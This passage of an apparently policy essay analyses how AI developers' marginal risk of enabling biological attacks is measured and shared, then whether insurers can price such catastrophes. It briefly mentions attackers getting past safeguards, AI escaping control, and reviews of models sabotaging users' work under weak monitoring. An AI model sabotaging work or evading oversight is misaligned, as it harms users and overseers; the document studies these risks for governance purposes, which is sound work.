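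How much withdrawing one model reduces the risk depends on the safeguards. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of getting past each developer's safeguards, independently of the others. The chance of getting help from at least one of the three is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. If one model is withdrawn, the chance is still 1 − 0.2², or 96%, so the added risk falls only from 0.85 points to 0.82. A reader's comment under the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* applies the same arithmetic to AI that escapes human control. In its example, going from three developers to two lowers the chance of disaster only from about 89% to 86%.

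Now suppose a developer can install stronger safeguards, which an attacker has only a 10% chance of getting past. The added risk depends on how many of the three developers do so:

| Developers with weak safeguards | Chance an attacker gets help from at least one | Added yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0.23 points |
| One | 84% | 0.72 points |
| Two | 96% | 0.83 points |
| All three | 99% | 0.85 points |

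If all three developers start with weak safeguards, one that strengthens its own alone cuts the added risk by about 0.02 points, while all three doing so cuts it by 0.62 points. Anthropic gave this collective action problem as its reason for changing its policy in February 2026.

The table also shows why that reasoning is dangerous. If every developer starts with strong safeguards, the first to weaken them adds 0.49 points, the second adds 0.11 and the third adds 0.02. Marginal risk is small mainly for developers that weaken their safeguards after others have. The real figures would differ, since a person who can get past one company's safeguards can probably get past another's, but the first developer to weaken its safeguards would still add most of the risk.

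*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in judging their own risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than the competitor.

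These are sensible conditions, but a company would struggle to show that it had met them. It would need to know how capable the other company's model is and how well that company's safeguards work, including any secret ones. Developers find this hard even for their own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

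Williams, Dreksler and colleagues also list three conditions that must hold for total misuse risk to stay the same when a second developer relaxes its safeguards. Attackers must already know about the weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt all three. For instance, an attacker might stick with a famous model and never learn that an obscure one would have helped. The case of the rerouted prompts shows that switching can take no effort, although it is only one case. A developer's true marginal risk is therefore probably above zero, but the developer has no good way to measure it.

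### Dividing the joint increase

There are several ways to divide the 0.85 points among three developers whose models are perfect substitutes.

| Method | Each developer's share | Sum of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a world where the other two models remain | 0 | 0 |
| Compare with a world without any of the models | 0.85 points | 2.55 points |
| Assign everything to whoever released first | 0.85 points for the first, 0 for the others | 0.85 points |
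| Average over every possible order of release | 0.28 points | 0.85 points |
| Divide by share of use (here 60%, 20% and 20%) | 0.51, 0.17 and 0.17 points | 0.85 points |

The top row shows a developer what would happen if it alone withdrew its model. A government deciding whether the whole industry needs stronger safeguards needs the joint figure of 0.85, which none of the developers would report under that method.

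Averaging each model's added risk over every order of release gives what game theorists call the Shapley value. This also works when the models differ. Suppose two models would each raise the risk by 0.85 points, while a weaker third would raise it by only 0.35. The weak model adds risk only if it comes out first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its share is about 0.12 points. The other two get about 0.37 each. But the calculation requires an estimate of the risk under every combination of models, so no developer could do it from its own data. Each model's share of use is much easier to find out, but dividing responsibility by use would assign little to a small company with terrible safeguards, even though attackers may prefer its model.

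Williams, Dreksler and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. The researchers also doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a rival had killed more passengers. Although marginal risk is a sound way to predict the effect of one company's decision, it does little to excuse a group of companies that could all have decided differently.

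### Models that leave no logs

Substitution is harder to deal with when one of the alternatives is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The developer can't search usage records or ban accounts for those copies, and users can modify them to remove the safeguards.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. If the gap is six months, perfect safeguards on every closed model would delay attackers' access to a dangerous capability by half a year but not prevent it. In the three-developer example, that delay would avoid about 0.43 points of risk. The gain recurs with each new level of capability, as long as the gap lasts, and each delay gives health agencies and suppliers of genetic material time to prepare. Open-weight models are also imperfect substitutes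 for closed ones, because some attackers lack the computing power and skill to run a large model.

Developers of open-weight models can defend a release by arguing that it adds little marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that this is true if the release only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. But it notes that most evaluations don't make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison made at release doesn't establish how much harm could follow. It recommends new tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially. A developer can run these tests on its own updates, but not on versions that others have modified and never published.

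A closed developer can argue that its safeguards will soon make little difference because an open-weight model will catch up, while an open developer can argue that its model adds little risk because closed models can already do more. Both can be right even as the total risk rises.

### What a developer stands to lose

Even if a developer could obtain a good estimate of the total risk, it would have less reason than society to act on the estimate.

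If a developer's model creates a 0.5% chance each year of an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage, the expected cost to society is $5 billion a year. A developer worth $200 billion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would save society $2.5 billion a year but the company only $500 million, so a company that considered only its own finances would not install it.

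The gap between society's expected loss and the company's widens as the damage grows. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a loss of that size had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, society's expected annual loss would be $80 billion, while the company's would still be $1 billion. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it would be insolvent long before it had paid for all the damage. About half of the average death toll in Righetti's scenario comes from the worst 5% of possibilities, so the cases that matter most to society are largely ones in which further damage would not add to the developer's loss.

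Even $1 billion may be too high, because the company pays only if a court connects the attack to its model. If there is a 50% chance of that, perhaps because the attacker could have used any of three models, the expected loss falls to $500 million.

The people who run AI companies would be exposed to an epidemic like everyone else, and many say they worry about one, so they care about more than the share price. But Trout gives other reasons to expect too little caution. Competitors benefit from one company's safety research without paying for it. A disaster at one company could also bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them, so each would like the others to spend on safety while it saves the money.

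There is also a "winner's curse". Suppose the true yearly risk from releasing a certain kind of model is 1%, and three companies estimate it at 0.3%, 1% and 3%. The company with the 0.3% estimate will be the most willing to release, so the estimate behind the first release is likely to be too low even though no company is biased.

### Who checks the estimate

A developer writes its own risk assessment, and a low estimate would justify a release that earns it money. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy decide whether it is adequate. At least 200 employees receive the full version, and staff can report violations of the policy anonymously. These checks are useful, but most of the people involved have a financial interest in the company.

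Outsiders have little to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 12 developers' frameworks and found that none of the developers had published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold material to comply with the law, protect trade secrets and privacy, or keep dangerous information from the public. It must say when it has removed something and try to explain why. In the September cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and their institutions because publicity might have harmed legitimate research, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026).

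Legal caution is a less attractive reason. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues point out that a company that has acknowledged a risk can't easily argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. A written estimate of a 1% yearly chance of an epidemic would be very useful to families suing the company after one. Similarly, after cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout thinks only public policy, such as disclosure laws, can fix this.

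Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, who see nearly everything, including material withheld from the public, and publish their opinion. But it requires a full review only if a report both omits information an outsider would need to judge the risk and covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research. Crossing a biological threshold doesn't trigger a full review. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met the research threshold, so the requirement should now apply to reports that omit such information. The review would also cover their biological sections.

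Outside reviews of biological assessments have so far been limited. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a new weapon. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a group of researchers agreed that it probably couldn't, but they had only the public evidence. They objected that the conclusion relied on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that the human participants in one computer-based test seemed to have had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers but had disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The reviewers wanted a third party to see all the private data and ask follow-up questions, and cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as an example of how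 this could work.

METR has carried out fuller reviews, but of misaligned models and the automation of AI research, not misuse. Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its report for a review of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. After reviewing Anthropic's section on automated research, METR expected the company to revise the public version.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but based on examples missing from the public version, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If the same were true of a biological assessment, people who had only the public version could not tell.

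### Pooling the evidence

The simplest remedy is for developers to tell one another about dangerous users. If one company bans an account and warns the others, they can look for the same person in their own logs. Anthropic shared its findings from the September cases with governments and industry partners, according to Leong, and the Frontier Model Forum exists partly for this purpose. However, none of the six member companies whose policies the Forum compared in 2025 was Chinese, and Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Developers also have no logs to share when people run these models on their own hardware.

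A government institute with access to secret intelligence could do more, because it could compare developers' logs with police and intelligence files. Ecologists count fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. The same idea could give a rough count of attempts that nobody has noticed. Suppose a government knows of 20 people who are seriously trying to start an epidemic, developers' logs identify 10, and four people are on both lists. The government has found four of the developers' 10, which suggests that it finds about 40% of all such people. The total would then be about:

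20 / 0.4 = 50

The two lists contain 26 different people, so about 24 would be on neither. Neither the government nor the developers could have worked this out alone.

The estimate would be shaky, since an overlap of two people instead of four would double it to 100. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make someone more likely to be on the other. If careless people turn up on both lists and careful ones on neither, the true number is higher. Still, the estimate would replace part of Righetti's guess about intent with evidence.

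Access to secret information doesn't guarantee a good estimate, as the American government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment showed. Its mistakes became known because an independent committee reviewed it. A government institute would also need independent reviewers with clearance to see the same information.

Common baselines would take much less effort. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently say what they compare a new model with. Suppose a fourth developer's model raises the yearly risk from 1.0% to 1.05%. The increase is 0.05 points compared with today's models and 0.9 points compared with the world before AI. Twenty such releases would add a percentage point, although each of the 20 developers could call its contribution small. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of this kind of gradual increase,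 which shifting baselines could hide.

Developers could report both figures, in percentage points. Koessler and colleagues explain why a relative increase is misleading: 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 10% rise in a yearly risk of 0.15% adds 0.015 percentage points, while a 10% rise in a risk of 1.0% adds 0.1 percentage points.

The most complete remedy is a joint estimate by an outside body, which could calculate the 0.85 points directly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a precedent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment, which covered the risk that AI agents inside those companies would act against their developers' wishes. It therefore isn't evidence about misuse, but it shows that competitors will take part in a shared assessment. For biological misuse, each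 company could privately give the outside body its trial results, its safeguards' failure rates and its counts of suspicious users. The outside body would add what governments and health agencies know and publish the total. Anthropic thinks its safety recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers have to justify their systems and whether their arguments are good enough.

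Antitrust law could limit what the companies do with the result. Agreeing to hold back a product is very different from sharing evidence about dangerous users, and could look like collusion. Trout notes that the US McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, and that this would help if AI companies formed a jointly owned insurer. Even then, the insurer could not arbitrarily exclude a company. Developers that agreed on a safety limit outside an insurance arrangement might not have the same protection.

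## Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a strong reason to estimate it well. The risks they agree to cover are therefore some evidence of which risks people can calculate. The evidence is imperfect, because an insurer may cover a risk it has never examined or refuse one whose odds it knows.

### Terrorism cover before and after 2001

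The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had argued since the 1980s that modern societies produce dangers nobody can calculate. His *Living in the world risk society* (2006) applied this to terrorism, where attackers deliberately exploit a society's weak points and the harm is no longer a matter of chance. Beck argued that societies used to accept the danger of accidents because they could compensate the victims, but that neither compensation nor calculation from past experience works when a catastrophe could threaten everyone. Governments then concentrate on prevention, even against dangers nobody has proved exist.

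Insurance is the main way of arranging compensation in advance. If Beck was right, insurers should have stopped covering large-scale terrorism after September 11, 2001, and at first many did. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that American insurers had typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, a record at the time, and they then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. The price that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The danger to one airport can hardly have grown that much in a few months, so at least one of the two prices was badly wrong.

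Some bank loans required terrorism cover that borrowers could no longer buy. Trout and colleagues describe how the shortage stopped major building projects and led airlines to ground aircraft.

Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, studied how the insurance industry and the government responded to terrorism losses. They found that insurers compensated the losses reasonably well, then worked with the government to rebuild the market so that many customers could buy terrorism cover again. They took this as evidence against many of Beck's earlier claims. But they also found the system fragile, because insurers' views of an uncertain risk could make cover scarce and leave some customers without any.

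The insurance market's recovery after the 2001 attacks shows that a deliberate catastrophe can be insured. It is weaker evidence that insurers can calculate the risk of one, because the government agreed to share the largest losses. The attacks also did about $80 billion of damage, far less than the threats to everyone that Beck had in mind would do.

### How a terrorism model works

Insurers who returned to the market needed prices, and modelling firms began to supply them. Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, wrote that human intelligence and intent set terrorism apart from other catastrophes. Major proposed borrowing methods from wartime research, such as game theory and the mathematics of searching for a hidden opponent. Major thought even a very simple model could help insurers, provided they had access to people who understood terrorism.

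RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, from about 2013, describes in detail a working model that the company sells. RMS combined 9,800 possible targets around the world with 35 types of attack to produce more than 90,000 simulated attacks. It then estimated the damage each would do to buildings, businesses and workers.

RMS assumes that terrorists want to do as much damage as they can in the easiest way available. They choose weapons that are easy to get, cheap and deadly, which usually means bombs, and they target famous places in large cities. New York accounts for 41% of the expected loss in the United States, and five cities account for more than three-quarters.

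Most plots fail because the authorities discover them. RMS estimates the chance of this from the number of people involved, since every member has friends and relatives who might give the plot away. Woo (2013), in *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling*, gave Congress the company's figures. The authorities stop 26% of plots with one member, 46% with two, 78% with five and 95% with ten. These figures closely fit a simple rule in which each member has a 74% chance of not exposing the plot:

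chance that a plot with n members goes undetected = 0.74^n

AI could undermine this protection. If an AI system let one person do work that used to take ten, the chance of escaping detection would rise from 5% to 74%. Woo told Congress that plots with weapons of mass destruction had only a slight chance of success because they need so many people. Whether that is still true depends on how much of a team's expertise a model can replace, which Anthropic has begun to test in trials with non-experts and generalists.

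RMS starts its estimate of how often attacks occur with court records instead of expert opinion. About 30 major plots in the United States led to convictions in the decade after 2001, and the company adds the few that the authorities failed to stop. Convictions are more reliable evidence than the experts' guesses in the government's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, but they leave out plots that nobody discovered or that the police ended quietly.

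The model's main output is an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance that losses will reach or exceed each amount. A catalogue of just three attacks, with invented figures, is enough to show how it works:

| Simulated attack | Yearly chance | Loss | Contribution to expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 in 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Large | 1 in 500 | $10 billion | $20 million |
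| Extreme | 1 in 10,000 | $200 billion | $20 million |

Adding up the chances from the bottom row upward gives a 0.01% chance each year of a loss of at least $200 billion, a 0.21% chance of at least $10 billion, and a 2.21% chance of at least $1 billion. Insurers usually read the curve at set points, such as the loss with a 1 in 100, 1 in 250 or 1 in 500 chance of happening in a year. Here those losses are $1 billion, $1 billion and $10 billion.

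If the extreme attack is really ten times as likely, at 1 in 1,000, the expected yearly loss rises from $60 million to $240 million, but the losses at the three usual points stay the same. An insurer that looked only at those points would not notice the difference.

### Objections to the models

Some critics say that nobody can model human behaviour. RMS replies that it models only terrorists' broad strategy, and that assuming they choose the most damaging attack available is cautious. This partly answers Brown and Cox's complaint, because the simulated attackers respond to security instead of following fixed odds. RMS also argues that it doesn't need classified files, since an insurer only has to estimate how likely an attack is, without predicting a particular one. But classified files on failed plots would improve that estimate too.

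RMS argues that yearly losses from conventional terrorism vary less than losses from natural disasters. Several hurricanes can strike in one year, as four did in Florida in 2004, but a successful attack would prompt the police and intelligence services to clamp down before a series could follow. The argument is reasonable for bombs, but a clampdown would come too late if the first attack had released a virus that was already spreading.

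Even for the attacks in the model, the standard deviation of yearly losses is almost six times the expected loss. Pooling works poorly because valuable buildings stand close together in the cities that terrorists prefer. Most of the damage on September 11 fell on a site of about 16 acres. Insurers call the danger that one event causes losses on many policies accumulation risk.

About half of the simulated attacks (47,000) use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Insurers can therefore buy an estimate for such attacks, but RMS says they almost always exclude them from coverage because the losses are highly uncertain and many would bankrupt any insurer that had to pay. The worst losses come close to the surplus of the American insurance industry (what insurers own beyond what they expect to owe), which was then about $600 billion.

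Nobody has tested the extreme end of these models against a real loss. According to Trout, underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer will cover, tend to regard the models as very uncertain but better than nothing. That is a fair reason to use them, but the uncertainty makes the price of a terrorism policy weak evidence of the true risk.

### The federal backstop

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. It requires insurers to offer terrorism cover with commercial property policies, and in return the federal government shares the largest losses, up to $100 billion, an arrangement called a backstop. Under the 2013 terms that RMS describes, an insurer first paid losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums, and the government then paid 85% of the rest. Evan Greenberg, who ran the large insurer ACE, said at the time that he would stop offering terrorism cover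 if the law lapsed, and that every other company he knew would do the same.

The present law expires at the end of 2027, according to BOMA International (2026), a trade group for building owners and managers. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend the programme through 2034 (Legal Newsline, *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism*, 2026). The Senate passed its own bill by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Both bills would add seven years, but they set different thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). At the end of September, Congress had not agreed on a single text.

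Mike Flood, the congressman who sponsored the House bill, said that the programme had never had a claim. By the rule for quiet years, 24 years without a claim show only that the yearly chance of one is probably below about 12.5%, which is too loose a bound to help an actuary much.

The backstop may also cover less of the loss from a biological attack than its size suggests, because the government shares only losses that insurers have agreed to cover, and most terrorism policies exclude biological attacks.

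### Nuclear power and the effect of a cap

Insurers have been more successful with nuclear power, although they had almost no past accidents to learn from. In the 1950s, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required utilities to carry insurance, specified who would be liable for an accident, and promised government help with the largest losses. Insurers then pooled their money in a joint body, American Nuclear Insurers.

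Its engineers inspect each site and raise the premium where they find problems. Trout reports that the engineers' ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and the industry's own safety index. The business has made money for decades, and insurers have grown confident enough to keep more of the risk they used to pass to reinsurers (the companies that insure insurers).

Trout's most striking evidence is a 1981 study that used nuclear insurers' premiums to infer how often they expected a serious accident. The answer was about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while the latest official estimate at the time was once in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found that the insurers' figure was the more accurate of the two. Trout describes the gap between the estimates as two orders of magnitude, but it is 50-fold.

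This shows that people with money at stake can make a more accurate estimate than the official one, even with little data. But the 1981 study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so some of the premiums may already have reflected it. Trout and colleagues say the insurers were accurate by the 1970s. Insurers also charge more when they are unsure, so a frequency calculated from premiums may partly reflect their caution.

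Estimates of reactor risk can also be checked sooner than estimates of epidemic risk. With 100 reactors running, a yearly accident rate of 1 in 400 per reactor means an accident every four years on average, and a rate of 1 in 20,000 means one every 200 years. A few decades are enough to tell which rate is closer. Distinguishing Righetti's baseline from a 1% yearly risk with similar confidence would take about 350 years without an attack.

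Nuclear insurers also limit what they can lose. They cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the reactor owners together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government backs the rest. Adjusted for inflation, the insurers' maximum is not much higher than it was in 1957. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, they would pay about 0.5% of it.

A cap like this makes the insurer's price almost independent of the worst cases. Take the three simulated attacks again, and suppose an insurer pays at most $1 billion for any of them:

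| | Society's expected yearly loss | Insurer's expected yearly payout |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance | $60 million | $22.1 million |
| Extreme attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance | $240 million | $23.0 million |

If the extreme attack becomes ten times as likely, society's expected loss quadruples, but the insurer's rises by only 4% because its payout is capped. An insurer could therefore misjudge the likelihood of that attack by a factor of ten and still charge nearly the right premium. The premium for capped cover is some evidence of how often losses occur, but very little evidence of how bad the worst ones would be.

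Nuclear reactor owners want to avoid accidents, and they let inspectors in. An insurer could inspect an AI developer's safeguards in a similar way, and might well learn to tell good ones from bad, but it couldn't inspect the attackers trying to get past them.

### What profitable years can hide

Cyber insurance is a closer parallel, because much of the damage it covers is deliberate. In 2017 a single cyberattack, NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion. Trout points out that cyber insurers still paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year, below their usual target of 40% to 60%. So insurers can make money covering harm done by adaptive adversaries, though Trout acknowledges that they do it partly by writing policies with many exclusions and low limits for catastrophes.

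A profitable record is also weak evidence that an insurer has priced rare losses correctly. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million a year in premiums and pays $40 million in ordinary claims, but has overlooked a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $10 billion loss. That chance adds $100 million a year to its expected claims, bringing them to 140% of premiums. Yet the insurer has an 82% chance of going 20 years without the large loss, paying out only 40% of premiums each year.

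Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, using historical data and models of disease. Insurers that covered business interruption had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some had thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled otherwise.

Trout concludes that insurers handle known risks competently, even when unsure of their size, but fail on risks they have never considered. Insurers have heard of AI-enabled bioterrorism, so on this view they might price it reasonably well. But the risks they handled well all had capped payouts, a record of similar events, or both. Life insurers could study centuries of natural epidemics. They presumably already bear some of the risk of a deliberate epidemic, since their policies cover deaths in epidemics, but nothing in Trout's evidence suggests that they have priced that risk separately.

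### Three reasons to refuse cover

An insurer may refuse a risk because nobody knows how likely the loss is, because one event would hit many customers together, or because it doesn't have enough money to pay the claims. Only the first reason would support Beck's view that the risk is incalculable.

A risk can be uninsurable even when its odds are known exactly. Suppose a number from 1 to 1,000 is drawn at random each year, and ten million people each lose $50,000 if it is 7. Each person's expected loss is $50 a year, but an insurer that covered them all would owe $500 billion at once if 7 came up. If investors want 5% a year for keeping that much money available, the capital costs $25 billion a year, or $2,500 per customer on top of the $50. Hardly anyone would buy the policy at that price, so no insurer would offer it.

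If each of the ten million people instead had a separate draw, the expected payout would still be $500 million a year, but pooling would keep the actual total close to that every year, and any large insurer could cover it. A large insurer could also cover the shared draw if only 1,000 people took part, because it would never owe more than $50 million. Correlated losses are a serious obstacle mainly when their total is large compared with the insurer's capital.

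Unknown odds make a risk hard to price, even when an insurer could easily pay the claim. The insurer can still base its price on the cautious end of its range of estimates, and a worried customer may accept it. The sale would show that both sides were willing to accept the uncertainty, but not that either had resolved it.

Catastrophic misuse combines all three problems, so it is hard to tell why an insurer refuses to cover it. If size were the only problem, an insurer could sell a $10 million policy for biological attacks and leave the rest to others. Terrorism insurers mostly exclude such attacks even from policies with limits, which suggests that size isn't the only problem. But this doesn't prove that the odds are the obstacle, because a single epidemic could trigger 10,000 policies of $10 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

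### What insurers cover in late 2026

Many insurers have been covering AI without meaning to. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of their exposure to AI agents in March 2026 came from older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. American insurers were in a similar position with terrorism before 2001.

Insurers are now preparing to remove this accidental cover. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files an exclusion with a state may not add it to every policy, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

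Insurers also sell policies written specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found companies advertising cover for risks such as false statements by chatbots, declining accuracy and deepfakes. The comparison reflects what insurers say in public, and a court might read the contracts differently. Some policies that Bloomberg Law describes cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain.

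AI insurance policies have limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A $50 million policy would pay 0.1% of the cost of a $50 billion attack. These policies mostly cover mistakes AI systems make in ordinary business, so they provide very little evidence about whether insurers could price misuse by terrorists.

Insurers already worry about correlated losses in ordinary business. Three companies supply more than 80% of the AI models that businesses use, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by Leung and colleagues, thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many customers.

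In the registration statement for its share sale, quoted by National Law Review, Anthropic warns investors that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," may lack the capacity or expertise to insure against a catastrophic AI incident. The company also says that its existing insurance may not cover all its liability for misuse by third parties. Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger in such a document, so the warning doesn't establish that insurers lack either capacity or expertise. More capital would fix only a shortage of capacity.

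Trout and colleagues made the clearest forecast in a July 2026 report. They expect conventional insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and virtually none for larger ones such as AI-enabled bioterrorism, mainly because the losses would be so large and would happen at the same time. They add that insurers will always struggle to price or control criminal misuse, since insurance can't replace law enforcement.

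The $50 billion line is a judgement, and the report's lead firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an interest in the subject. Leung and colleagues list it among the providers of AI insurance, and it employs Cristian Trout, who also wrote the 2025 paper. The firm stands to gain if readers believe the report's more optimistic forecast, that cover for businesses using AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030. The forecast about bioterrorism is less obviously self-serving because it concerns a product that ordinary insurers won't sell, although it does support the report's case for new institutions.

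### Who could carry the rest

Trout and colleagues propose several arrangements for losses that ordinary insurers won't cover. Each eases a different obstacle.

| Proposal | Who pays after a catastrophe | Obstacle it eases | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | AI developers together | Lack of expertise, and some of the shortage of capital | Few members, all exposed to the same event |
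| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Shortage of capital | Somebody still has to estimate the odds |
| State backstop | The government, above a set level | Shortage of capital, and correlated losses too large for insurers | Developers may take less care if the cover is cheap |

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. If AI developers formed one, they would insure one another, so each would have a reason to check the others' safeguards. The mutual could also draw on their staff for knowledge that ordinary insurers lack. Nuclear reactor owners already have a mutual. After Three Mile Island, they set up a system in which operators inspect one another's plants, and the mutual gives discounts to plants that do well.

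A mutual insurer owned by five AI developers could not spread risk the way a car insurer does, because a single attack might bring claims against all five. It also could not pay for the worst cases, since five companies worth $200 billion each are worth $1 trillion together, a small fraction of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

Trout doubts that developers would form a mutual insurer on their own, and recommends a law that requires them to carry substantial cover for specified catastrophes. The law would stop a developer from meeting the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned. Even crude premiums, based on little more than the size of a company's operations, would make developers pay now for some of the harm they might cause later. Such premiums could slow excessive deployment, but they wouldn't reward a company for having better safeguards than its competitors.

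Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors, who earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. A trust holds the money from the start, so the insurer knows it will be there. Investors have far more capital than insurers, but they charge heavily for it, and these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover.

A bond's price would be an unreliable guide to the odds of a catastrophe, though some people hope to use it that way. Suppose investors want an extra 5% to hold a one-year bond that becomes worthless if AI misuse causes an epidemic. If they cared only about their average return, that price would imply a probability of about 4.8% (0.05 / 1.05). But investors who believed the chance was 1% might ask for the same 5% because they distrusted their own estimate, or because an epidemic would also hurt their other investments. Investors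 would also know much less about the AI system than its developer does. Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds can't replace risk assessment.

Changes to liability law could also remove insurers' uncertainty about who would have to pay, though not about how likely an attack is. If an attacker could have used any of three models, an insurer has to guess how a court would divide the blame. The law could name one responsible party in advance, as it does for nuclear accidents, or make the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer could not.

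A state backstop covers the largest losses, because a government can borrow and tax after a catastrophe instead of holding the money beforehand. Trout and colleagues argue that governments already bear this risk, since they would have to provide relief whether or not they had promised to. A government that promised relief in advance could demand premiums and better security in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which would help them estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

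The effects of government backing depend heavily on its terms. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism programme as a pure subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged carelessness. The nuclear scheme requires reactor owners to pay for a large share of the damage first, and it has earned the government a modest profit.

To charge a fair premium, the government would need the same probability that insurers lack. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 would lead to a premium a thousand times higher than a chance of 1 in 100,000. The government could survive an error that might bankrupt an insurer, but a premium a thousand times too low would give developers very little reason to reduce the risk.
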